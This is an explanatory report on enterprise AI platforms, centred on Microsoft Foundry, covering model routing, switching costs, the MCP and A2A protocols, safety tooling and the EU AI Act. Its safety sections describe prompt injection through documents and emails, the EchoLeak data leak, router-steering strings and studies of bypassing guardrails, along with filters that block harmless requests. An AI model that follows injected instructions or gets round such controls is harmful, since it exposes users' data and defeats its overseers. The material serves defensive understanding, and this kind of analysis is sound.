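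Outsiders may also be able to influence which model the router chooses. Shafran and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, added short strings of text to requests and got several routers to send them to the more expensive model. The attack only raised the bill, but it showed that text in a request can steer a router, and the text of an invoice comes from outside the insurer.

Developers can avoid much of this by limiting the router to models they have tested. New models then stay out until someone adds them, and the router is still limited to that list during an outage. For specialised or regulated work, Microsoft recommends calling one fixed model directly. The insurer could do that for decisions to refuse a claim, and leave greetings and summaries to the router.

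## What do developers build with, and how hard is it to leave?

Developers can sometimes change the model behind an agent by editing one line of settings, although they then have to retest the agent. Replacing the tools around the model takes longer. These tools run the agent, connect it to company records, store what it has learned and deliver it to users, and each cloud company sells its own set.

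### From first code to first user

The developers of the insurer's claims agent would probably start in a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot, which writes and edits code from instructions in plain English. The insurer can run the resulting code on any cloud. *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* (Hollan, 2026) explains that developers can now create a Foundry agent from the GitHub Copilot app, so the assistant is also a route into Microsoft's platform.

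Next, developers need a software kit that supplies the code for the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls. Microsoft's Agent Framework, one such kit, is open source, and according to Brady it also works with Anthropic's kit for Claude agents.

The agent then needs somewhere to run. Foundry's hosted agents give each session a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) with its own processor time, memory and files. Developers can bring code written with other kits, such as LangGraph. Since November, they can instead use the Microsoft Copilot harness, in public preview. Microsoft then runs the loop, and the developers supply only instructions, knowledge and tools. This saves work at the start, but the insurer has no loop of its own to move to another platform.

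The agent needs a search system to answer questions from company documents. Such a system usually splits documents into passages, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the passages closest in meaning to the question. Foundry IQ does this across SharePoint files, databases and other sources, so the developers don't have to build a separate index for each.

Foundry can also store memory between sessions. User memory holds facts and preferences, while procedural memory holds lessons about how to do the work. In Microsoft's early results on Tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, procedural memory raised the success rate by 7 to 14 percentage points.

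Before launch, the developers run the agent on test cases and score the results. Foundry can write scoring criteria from the agent's description, and a separate open-source tool, ASSERT, turns written policies into tests. Foundry's tracing also covers agents built with other firms' kits. If the agent keeps making the same mistakes, the developers can fine-tune its model.

Finally, they publish the agent to Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the claims handlers already work and their existing permissions apply. A software firm could also sell its agent through Microsoft's marketplace.

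| Step | Microsoft | Closest Amazon product | Closest Google product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | GitHub Copilot | Kiro | Antigravity |
| Software kit | Agent Framework | Strands Agents | Agent Development Kit |
| Agent runtime | Foundry Agent Service | Bedrock AgentCore | Agent Engine |
| Company data | Foundry IQ | Bedrock Knowledge Bases | Vertex AI Search |
| Evaluation and tracing | Foundry's evaluators and traces | AgentCore's evaluation and observability tools | Vertex AI evaluation, Cloud Trace |
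| Fine-tuning | Foundry fine-tuning | Bedrock model customisation | Vertex AI tuning |
| Route to users | Teams, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's marketplace | Amazon Quick, AWS Marketplace | Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud Marketplace |

A customer can therefore find a substitute for almost every part. The biggest difference is in the last row. Google has an office suite of its own, but Amazon has nothing with a comparable number of daily users.

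### Two open protocols

Ten agent products and 100 business systems would need 1,000 connectors if every pair had its own. With a shared protocol, each product and each system needs only one, for a total of 110. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as a shared protocol for connecting models to tools.

The owner of a business system runs an MCP server, a program that lists the available tools and carries out requests to use them. Suppose the claims agent's model decides to look up a policy. The agent runtime sends the server a message whose main part looks like this (the tool and policy are invented):

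```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_policy",
            "arguments": {"policy_number": "H-2071"}}}
```

The server checks the runtime's credentials, queries the database and replies:

```json
{"result": {"resultType": "complete",
            "content": [{"type": "text",
                         "text": "Burst pipes: covered. Excess: $250."}]}}
```

The runtime passes the text to the model. The server can also reply that it needs more input, such as the handler's confirmation before it changes a record. The runtime then gets the answer from the handler and resends the request. Since July 2026, every request carries all the information the server needs to process it, so a large firm can spread requests over many machines without tracking which machine handled the previous one.

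Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, lets one agent hand work to another. Suppose the insurer uses an outside building firm that has its own agent for quoting repairs. The firm publishes an "agent card" at a fixed place on its website, describing what the agent can do and how to reach it. The insurer's agent reads the card and asks the firm's agent for a quote to replace two metres of pipe.

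The building firm's agent replies with a task number and a status. The status might go from "submitted" to "working", then to "input required" when the agent needs a photograph, and finally to "completed". The agent returns the quote as an "artifact", the protocol's term for the finished product. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the insurer never sees the other agent's model, memory or tools. The building firm can therefore move its agent to another cloud, update the card and keep working with the insurer.

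#### Who governs the protocols, and why rivals use them

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2025, and it moved to the fund on 17 August 2026. Competing firms help run both protocols. For example, Caitie McCaffrey, a Microsoft engineer, is a core maintainer of MCP. In *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, McCaffrey (2026) describes a new rule that gives developers at least twelve months' formal warning before a feature is removed.

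Rivals share the protocols mainly because connectors make the products they sell more valuable. A maker of accounting software will readily write one MCP server that works with every platform, but it might not write a separate connector for the third-largest platform. Microsoft says MCP let Foundry grow from dozens of integrations to thousands. Sharing the protocols didn't require any large cloud company to give up an important source of income, because these companies earn money from the models and machines on either side of the connection.

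Neutral ownership also makes it safer for Microsoft to build on a protocol that Anthropic invented, or for Amazon to build on one from Google. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) makes this argument and notes that A2A's 150 or more supporters include direct competitors. The foundation is promoting its own project, but IBM's decision to merge its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025 supports the argument.

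MCP seems to have spread quickly. The project's announcements report over 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits in December 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and nearly half a billion in July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems download the same kit many times, so the number of developers is far smaller. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) lists insurance among the industries already using A2A in production but does not report how much traffic A2A carries.

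An open protocol can also create work for developers when it changes. MCP's July update dropped sessions, so developers whose servers relied on them had to rewrite code. Ghumare warns that almost every A2A guide from 2025, including his own, is now wrong in its details.

### What makes leaving expensive

A switching cost is whatever a customer must spend or give up to change suppliers. MCP and A2A standardise the messages between systems but leave most of these costs in place.

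| What the customer has built up | Why moving is costly | Do MCP and A2A remove the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Wording that suits one model may confuse another | No |
| Fine-tuned weights | An add-on works only with its base model, and customers usually can't download a tuned closed model | No |
| Agent memory | Each runtime stores memory in its own way | No, unless the customer keeps it in its own database behind an MCP server |
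| Data | Copying files takes time, and the search index stays behind | Partly, because an agent elsewhere can query the data where it is |
| Identity and permissions | Security staff have to recreate access rules | Partly, because MCP lets the firm's own sign-in system decide who can use a server |
| Staff skills | People know one set of tools | Partly, because knowledge of the protocols carries over |
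| Spending commitments | The customer owes the minimum even after leaving | No |

A spending commitment can outweigh everything else in the table. Suppose the insurer uses just enough of Azure to meet its minimum, the contract has 18 months left, and the claims agent accounts for $11,000 a month of that use. If the insurer moves the agent and finds no other use for Azure, it still owes Microsoft $198,000 over those 18 months, and would pay another $99,000 to a rival offering the same service at half the price. It would do better to wait until the contract ends, or until other Azure projects have grown enough to replace the agent's spending.

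Fine-tuned weights are easier to move when the base model is open. The insurer can keep its own copy of a tuned open-weight model and run it on another cloud. Millward reports that in October Nadella listed "Can I own the weights?" among the questions customers now ask.

Know-how is harder to price. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses it with a two-period mathematical model. In the first period, a firm adapts one supplier's AI model for its users and gains experience that makes that family of models cheaper to adapt later. In the second, a rival supplier arrives. If the firm learns enough from experience, the first supplier does best by charging a low initial fee, because early use helps it keep the customer. Microsoft's half-price offer on MAI Code 2 until May 2027 fits this strategy, but it could equally be an ordinary launch discount.

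Xu and colleagues also find that the first supplier has more trouble keeping a customer that can apply what it has learned to a rival's model. Developers have some control over how much carries over. For example, a test that checks whether the agent found the right clause will work with any model, but the developer would have to rewrite one that checks for GPT's usual phrasing.

### Moving the claims agent

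Suppose the insurer's agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol in Foundry. The insurer first switches to a Claude model, also in Foundry, and a year later moves the agent to Amazon Bedrock but keeps the same model.

| Part of the agent | First move: new model, same platform | Second move: same model, new cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool descriptions | Rewrite those the new model misreads | Keep |
| Test claims | Keep, but run and score them again | Keep, but run them again |
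| Fine-tuning | Train again from the saved examples | Train again, if the new cloud offers tuning for that model |
| The loop | Keep | Keep if the insurer wrote it; rebuild if it used the Copilot harness |
| Tools | Keep | Keep the MCP servers, but change addresses and credentials |
| Document search | Keep | Rebuild the index and its access rules |
| Memory | Keep, but check how the new model uses it | Export and convert it, or start again |
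| Agent's identity | Keep | Create a new one and grant it access |
| Guardrails and tracing | Keep the settings, but test again | Set up again with Amazon's tools |
| Access from Teams | Keep | Build a separate connection |
| Contracts | Review the new model maker's terms | Agree terms with Amazon; still owe Microsoft any minimum |

Most of the work in the first move is testing. If the developers have 400 past claims to test with, an agent that is right 95% of the time could score from about 93% to 97% by chance. They could easily miss a drop of one percentage point, which at 100,000 claims a month would mean 1,000 more wrong answers. A cautious team would run both models side by side on live claims before switching.

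Each additional AI company also creates work for the insurer's lawyers and security staff, because it brings its own security review, model documentation and data agreement (Costa, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, 2026). Buying through one platform can simplify the billing, but the insurer still needs to know where its customers' data goes.

Suppose the first move takes two engineers three weeks, at $5,000 a week each, and cuts the monthly model bill from $11,000 to $7,000. (These figures are invented.) The move costs $30,000 and pays for itself in seven and a half months.

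The second move takes longer because the developers have to rebuild most of what surrounds the model. If it takes the same two engineers 17 weeks, it costs $170,000. The insurer is unlikely to recover that through cheaper tokens. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that different providers charged almost identical prices for the same closed model. The insurer would need another reason to move, such as a large discount on its overall cloud contract or data already stored on Amazon's machines.

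The insurer could also move only part of the agent. Foundry's toolbox puts an agent's tools behind one MCP address, which any MCP-compatible agent can use. An agent on Bedrock could keep calling that address, so the developers wouldn't have to reconnect each tool, but the insurer would then depend on both clouds to answer one claim.

### How often do firms switch?

Multi-homing means using several competing suppliers at once, and Demirer and colleagues have the most detailed data on it. Three of the four researchers work for platforms under study: Andrey Fradkin at Amazon, alongside Boston University, and Nadav Tadelis and Sida Peng at Microsoft. Mert Demirer works at MIT. However, the paper's data on individual firms comes from Microsoft and would be hard to get any other way.

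The study combines two datasets. One comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one API. The other is Microsoft's daily record of how much each Azure customer used each model from July 2023 to June 2025.

The share of Azure firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% to almost 50% over those two years. In June 2025, most firms using several models still sent more than 90% of their use to one, though a substantial share sent at least 15% to a second. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms were trying out other models rather than relying on several for different tasks.

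The data can't show how many firms used several clouds. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Azure at the time, so a firm that used both GPT-4o and its smaller version counted as multi-homing even though it depended on one model maker. A firm that used GPT on Azure and Claude on Bedrock could count as using only one model.

A firm can also depend on a second model even when it sends 90% of its tokens to the first. Suppose a firm sends 95% of its tokens to a cheap model and 5% to one that costs 25 times as much per token. The expensive model then accounts for 57% of the bill and probably handles the firm's hardest work.

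A 2026 version of the paper, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, uses only the OpenRouter data. The Azure figures therefore stop before Microsoft added Claude to Foundry and before Amazon and Google began offering OpenAI's models.

On OpenRouter, developers change models quickly. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all use, and none of them existed in February. Much of this switching is between models from the same maker. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while other makers' models were barely affected. This could mean that developers' prompts and experience tied them to Claude, or that they preferred it.

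Price has a modest effect on which providers and models developers use. When several providers on OpenRouter offer the same open-weight model, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a provider that cuts its price by 10% gets about 11% more use. That is small, given that developers can switch providers by changing a setting. OpenRouter's software also chooses providers partly on price, so developers' own response may be even smaller. Across different models, *State of AI* (2026) finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This understates buyers' sensitivity to price, because better models tend to cost more.

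OpenRouter usage is a poor guide to what large companies do. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running language models. Many of its customers are start-ups that chose it because they wanted to switch easily, and they pay an added 5.5% fee for this when they buy credits.

Costa cites a January 2026 survey of executives at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies, in which 81% said they were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% about eight months earlier. In another survey, only 11% of teams had changed model provider in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider. The first survey comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and the second from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that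 has invested in Anthropic.

Costa argues that firms add suppliers without dropping any because different models are good at different things. The legal software company Harvey, for example, built its product entirely on OpenAI's models, then added Anthropic's and Google's in 2025 after its own tests showed that no single model was best at every legal task.

But high switching costs would produce the same survey results. A firm that found its old agents too expensive to move would leave them where they were and use new suppliers for new projects, adding suppliers but rarely replacing any. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to follow individual agents and see whether firms keep old ones on a model they no longer choose for similar new work.

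Some large firms pay for the ability to switch between models. JPMorgan built an internal portal for more than 200,000 employees that can use different companies' models, because it did not want to be "beholden to any one model provider".

### Does a platform prevent lock-in?

According to Millward, Nadella told investors in October that products such as Copilot and GitHub keep customers from being locked in to one model. Critics reply that customers become dependent on the platform instead.

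Nadella is largely right about models. In the claims example, switching models within Foundry leaves the agent's tools, data, memory and identity in place, and costs less than a fifth as much as the move to Amazon. A team that uses a router also has less reason to tune its prompts to one model, so it builds up less of the know-how that makes switching harder. But the team can still choose only from the platform's catalogue. In late 2025, for example, Demirer and colleagues found Gemini models only on Google's own services.

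The critics are right about the rest of the agent. CRN reports that in July, Nadella described a system in which "the harness, context, memory and action space are separate from any one model family". The harness is the software that runs the agent's loop, and the action space is what the agent is allowed to do. Separating these four parts from the model makes the model easy to replace, but if Microsoft supplies all four, the insurer would have to rebuild them on another cloud.

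The cost of leaving limits how much Microsoft could overcharge. If leaving costs $170,000 and the insurer expects to use the agent for three more years, Microsoft could charge almost $57,000 a year more than Amazon before switching would save the insurer money. Competition for new customers holds down prices for existing ones if Microsoft has to charge everyone the same. But large customers negotiate their own contracts, and those that can't easily leave have less bargaining power at renewal.

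Microsoft also sells ways to reduce this dependence. Its hosted agents can run code built with other firms' kits, and its tracing and testing tools work with agents built elsewhere. The insurer could write its own agent loop, keep its prompts, tests and memory in its own storage, and connect everything through MCP, but it would then have to maintain software that Microsoft otherwise would.

Whether a portable design is worth the money depends on how likely the insurer is to leave. Suppose the design cuts the cost of a later move from $170,000 to $70,000 but takes $20,000 a year to maintain. If the insurer has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, portability saves it an average of $10,000 a year. To break even, it would also need at least $10,000 a year in better terms from Microsoft. A firm spending $11,000 a month on one agent may not have enough bargaining power for that, but a bank with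 hundreds of agents could spread the cost across all of them.

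## What safety tools come with a platform, and how well do they work?

If the insurer moves its claims agent from Foundry to Bedrock and keeps the same Claude model, the agent will still refuse to explain how to build a bomb, because Anthropic trained the model to refuse. Microsoft's filters, access rules and logs do not transfer, so the insurer has to set up Amazon's.

Model makers train models to refuse by rewarding good responses to dangerous or sensitive requests. This training changes the model's parameters, so the behaviour comes with the model on any platform. However, a model may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) found that even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals.

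A guardrail sits outside the model, so the platform can update it without retraining the model, apply it to every model in the catalogue and record what it blocks. But it only covers requests that pass through it, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave it out.

### From testing to monitoring

Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Microsoft's main tool for this is PyRIT, which it released as open source in 2024. If the insurer's testers want to know whether the claims agent would reveal another customer's address, they can have one model write attempts, which PyRIT sends to the agent, and another model score the replies. The attacking model can read each reply and try again. The testers then see what share of attempts succeeded, but the scoring model makes mistakes, and a low share is little evidence of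 safety against kinds of attack that the tool didn't try.

Microsoft also has people test and review its products. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 100 operations by its AI red team in 2025, and nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026. If those numbers are typical, most products get a review but no separate red-team operation. The counts measure effort, and the share of reviews that delayed or changed a product would be more informative to outsiders.

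Once the agent is running, filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. Foundry's standard filter uses classifiers to rate text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale, and by default it blocks anything rated medium or above. Customers can make it stricter or looser, but they need Microsoft's approval to turn it off completely. An insurer might well want a looser setting for violence, so that the filter doesn't block descriptions of injuries in claims.

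Instructions hidden in documents need a separate check. A language model receives the developer's instructions and the contents of a document as one stream of tokens, and nothing in its design reliably separates instructions from information. Attacks that exploit this weakness are called prompt injection. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier that looks for such attacks in users' messages and in documents. Microsoft also uses "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions. Hines and colleagues, who developed the method at Microsoft, reported in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) that it cut the attack success rate from more than 50% to below 2%.

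A third approach, TaskTracker, compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads a document, looking for signs that the model has taken on a new task. Developers who only call the model through an API can't use TaskTracker because they don't have access to that internal activity.

Another check, Foundry's groundedness detection, compares answers with their sources. If the agent writes that the excess is $150 and the policy sets it at $250, the check should flag the sentence. It doesn't check whether the source is right, so an answer that faithfully quotes last year's policy would pass. Amazon's stricter Automated Reasoning checks translate a written policy into formal logic and test the answer against it. They suit a rule such as "claims over 90 days old need a manager", but not a judgement about whether damage was gradual.

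#### Limits on what an agent can do

A filter can stop only the attacks it detects, while limits on an agent's permissions work even when an attack goes undetected. If the claims agent has no permission to approve payments, the hidden instruction in the invoice can't make it approve one.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is an open format for such limits. Brady describes five points where developers can place rules: the input, the model call, the agent's stored state, the use of a tool, and the output. The insurer could let the agent read any policy the claims handler may read, but require her approval before it changes a record. Unlike a classifier, a rule like this gives the same result every time. However, if the handler sees 200 approval requests a day, she may start clicking "yes" without reading them.

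Controls on outgoing network traffic do a similar job. If the agent can only contact the policy database and the building firm, an attacker who tricks it into collecting customers' addresses has fewer ways to get them out. The attacker could still try to send the addresses through a permitted channel, such as a message to the building firm.

These limits depend on knowing which agent is acting. An agent with its own identity in Entra doesn't have to use an employee's password, and administrators can block it without blocking anyone else. Agent 365, which Microsoft launched in May 2026 at $15 per user per month, keeps a register of a company's agents, including ones built on other firms' platforms. It shows administrators who owns each agent, what it can access and what it has done. The register covers only the agents the company can find, so it may miss one that an employee runs on a personal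 account. Brady reports that developers can now also register outside agents in Foundry itself.

Logs let the insurer reconstruct what happened. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance From Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes a Microsoft design that links each written policy to a control, monitoring of that control, and evidence for an auditor. For a disputed claim, the insurer would want to know which model produced the answer, which policy wording it was given, and who approved the decision. The logs also contain customers' personal details, so they need protection too.

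#### Abuse monitoring

Guardrails usually judge one request at a time, while abuse monitoring looks for patterns across an account. Microsoft's classifiers sample customers' prompts and outputs, and authorised staff may review suspicious ones. Microsoft can store this material for up to 30 days. Some customers with sensitive data, such as hospitals, can get approval to opt out of storage and human review, which improves privacy but leaves Microsoft with less data for detecting abuse.

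When OpenAI's models run on Azure, OpenAI doesn't see the prompts, so finding abuse is mainly Microsoft's job. Someone who spreads suspicious requests across Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud may look harmless on each.

Amazon and Google sell counterparts to most of these controls.

| Control | Microsoft | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output filters | Foundry guardrails | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor, Gemini safety filters |
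| Detection of prompt injection | Prompt Shields, spotlighting | Bedrock Guardrails | Model Armor |
| Checks against sources | Groundedness detection | Contextual grounding, Automated Reasoning checks | Grounding checks in Vertex AI |
| Limits on tools and network | Agent Control Specification, egress controls | AgentCore Policy, private networks | VPC Service Controls |
| Agent identities | Entra Agent ID, Agent 365 | AgentCore Identity | Agent identities in Google Cloud |
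| Logs | Foundry tracing | AgentCore Observability, CloudTrail | Cloud Trace, Cloud Audit Logs |

The defaults differ more than the table shows. A Bedrock customer has to create a guardrail and attach it to an application, whereas Foundry applies its standard filter unless the customer changes it.

### Why accurate filters raise so many false alarms

Suppose customers send a platform 10 million requests a month, and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, or 1,000 in total. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests finds 950 and misses 50. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, it raises about 50,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

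In general, the share of flags that are right is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the share of harmful requests the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. When harm is rare, f matters far more than d. Raising d from 95% to 100% adds only 50 catches. For half of the flags to be right, f would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

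Whether the platform should block everything the filter flags depends on the kind of harm. Blocking stops about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one, so it makes sense if letting a harmful request through does more than 53 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Help with a biological weapon would easily meet that test but an insult probably wouldn't, which is a reason to set a different threshold for each category.

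Human review of every flag would be expensive. At a minute each, 51,000 flags would take about 850 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work for five people. A slower, more accurate second model could screen the flags before people review them. If it keeps 95% of the real cases and clears 90% of the false ones, about 900 real cases and 5,000 false ones remain, which would take reviewers about 100 hours. The second model helps less if both models make mistakes on the same kinds of text.

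Abuse monitoring partly solves this problem by adding up each user's alarms over many requests. A harmless user who sends 200 requests will trigger one false alarm on average. If false alarms were random, fewer than 1 in 200 such users would trigger five or more, while someone who sent 20 harmful requests would trigger about 19 alarms. But some harmless users trigger far more false alarms than others. A security analyst who studies malicious software all day may trigger more alarms than an actual attacker.

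Customers like that analyst have good reason to ask for weaker filters, and the platform then relies on knowing who the customer is. Other customers turn filters off because the false alarms are annoying. The temptation is greater with agents, because each task involves many checks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the three guardrail checks in the insurer's example would interrupt about 1,500 of its 100,000 monthly claims. A 30-step task with one check per step would trigger at least one false alarm 14% of the time. Turning the filter off prevents these interruptions but leaves only the model's own training to stop harmful requests.

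### What outside tests have found

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured both kinds of error in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* (2025) by sending 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones to three large cloud platforms, which it didn't name. The table applies Unit 42's results for input filters to the 10 million requests above.

| Platform | Malicious prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Harmful requests found, of 1,000 | False alarms |
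|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | About 53% | 0.1% | 530 | 10,000 |
| Second | About 91% | 0.6% | 910 | 60,000 |
| Third | About 92% | 13.1% | 920 | 1.3 million |

The second platform's filter performed much like the one in the worked example. The third caught barely more attacks than the second but blocked over 20 times as many harmless prompts, many of them requests to review code. The first platform blocked only one harmless prompt, so its true rate could be as high as the second's. The difference between the second and third platforms is too large for chance to explain, though Palo Alto Networks has a reason to find fault because it sells competing security products.

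These were mostly known kinds of attack, and filters do worse against people who adapt. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett and colleagues (2025) tested six detection systems, including Microsoft's Prompt Shields and one from Meta. They altered malicious text but kept it readable to a model, and some systems missed every altered attack. Most of the team worked at Mindgard, which sells AI security testing.

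The strongest evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). A team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Spotlighting was one of the 12, so its figure of below 2% probably holds only for attackers who don't know about it or don't try to get around it. The researchers had far more skill and patience than a typical fraudster, but successful attacks can spread once published.

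In June 2025 the security company Aim Labs disclosed a similar failure in a real product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and called the flaw EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could later leak company data without the employee clicking on anything. The email got past Microsoft's injection classifier. The more important defence here was the set of limits on where Copilot could send data, which also had a gap. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the disclosure and said it had affected no customers.

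Narrower filters can do better. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's filter for questions about chemical weapons and similar dangers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. The filter refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and needed 23.7% more computing. These are the company's own figures, but it also invited outsiders to attack a public version, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels.

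Attacks also take more time and effort than they used to. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, but more than seven hours with another released six months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues) put the success rate of prompt injection at roughly half when an attacker had ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, so a single malicious email would usually fail, but a criminal who sent thousands could expect many to work.

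Microsoft says it has improved Prompt Shields over the past year, so the 2025 results may understate how well it works now. The insurer can test the filter with its own agent by running a few thousand past requests through the filter to count false alarms, then paying a red team to attack it.

### The same model by different routes

The same model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. The maker can add instructions, web search and links to official websites to its own chatbot app. A developer who calls the model through an API has to add these separately. Without a search tool, for example, the model may give a voting deadline from its training data that has since changed.

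An insurer that likes how Claude behaves on Anthropic's website therefore can't assume it will behave the same way in Foundry, where Microsoft's filters and the insurer's own instructions apply. The insurer has to test the whole agent through the same route its staff will use.

### Who is responsible for what

If the claims agent runs on GPT-5.6 in Foundry, three firms share responsibility for it: OpenAI made the model, Microsoft hosts it, and the insurer built and uses the agent. Their contracts divide the duties somewhat differently from the European Union's AI Act.

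Microsoft's contracts make it responsible for running a secure service. Microsoft says in its documentation on shared responsibility that it manages the computing infrastructure and hosting, and applies security practices such as threat modelling. In return, the insurer, like every customer of Microsoft's AI services, must follow an enterprise code of conduct that includes a call for human oversight of decisions with serious consequences for people. An agent that refused claims without any human involvement could therefore breach the insurer's contract, even if the refusals were correct.

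Contracts also give customers a financial reason to keep some guardrails on. Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over the output of certain AI services, but only if they apply the measures in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. For some uses, these include filters that detect copied text or code. A customer who turns off a required filter to avoid false alarms could lose Microsoft's legal defense.

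The AI Act gives duties to whoever develops a model or system and to whoever uses it.

| Firm | Role in the insurer's example | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model, give information to firms that build on it, follow a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also assess serious risks and report incidents |
| Microsoft | Host | No separate set of duties for hosting another firm's model; full duties as provider of its own MAI models and of Copilot |
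| Insurer | Provider and deployer of the claims agent | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious; much more if the use is high-risk |

The insurer counts as a provider because it built the agent and runs it under its own name, even though it rents the model. Its duties depend heavily on the kind of insurance. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not handling burst-pipe claims. A health insurer would have to manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone most of the duties for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027.

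The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Most large model makers, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, as enforcement approached, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work fits the code.

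This arrangement is weakest when a platform hosts another company's model. The platform often knows most about how customers use the model, because it runs the filters and abuse monitoring. But the Act places the main duties on the model's maker, who may never see customers' requests, and on the customer, who sees only its own. The maker and the platform can agree to share information about incidents, but outsiders rarely see the terms.

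### Microsoft's promises about its own models

Microsoft has published two sets of commitments that go beyond individual products. One, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), sets out how the company decides whether a powerful model is safe to release. It dates from February 2025, and Microsoft revised it a year later.

The framework covers five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; escape from human control; and large-scale manipulation. Microsoft first tests its most advanced models on general skills such as reasoning and software engineering. It runs these tests during and after initial training, after later training, before release, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier-level ability, testers assess it more deeply, using fine-tuning and tools to try to bring out its full abilities.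 They then rate each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium with ordinary safeguards. A model rated high or critical needs further safeguards that bring the rating down to medium or below. Microsoft commits to pausing development and release if it can't lower the rating that far.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches "high" if it gives someone with low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly destructive attack. For autonomy, a model can reach "high" by completing most coding tasks on its own as well as an expert could. The framework has no thresholds for loss of control or manipulation. In its transparency report, Microsoft says it updated the framework "to address loss of control risks". So far it has added loss of control to the list and is still researching how to test for it.

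The ratings also depend on how reliably a model refuses. A model counts as low-risk for biological weapons if it doesn't answer dangerous questions, even if it has the knowledge to answer them. Microsoft can therefore move a model with dangerous knowledge from high risk to low by training it to refuse or putting a filter in front of it. Given the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*, such a rating deserves trust only if skilled attackers first tried hard to break the safeguards. The next section covers how companies restrict access to the most dangerous abilities.

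The framework mainly covers models that Microsoft builds. It also applies when Microsoft fine-tunes a model using more than a third of the computing power that trained the original, far more than ordinary customisation ever uses. For GPT and Claude in Foundry, customers rely mostly on assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic.

#### The code of conduct for MAI models

The second document, Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, describes how the company's own models should behave. Microsoft opened the draft to six weeks of public consultation on 14 September 2026, after five to six months of work, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

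Microsoft's MAI models have some absolute rules, according to Gibson's (2026) *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*. They must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and neither users nor the businesses deploying the models can override this. They must also accept correction and shutdown, stay within their assigned task, and apply the same limits to any agents they delegate work to.

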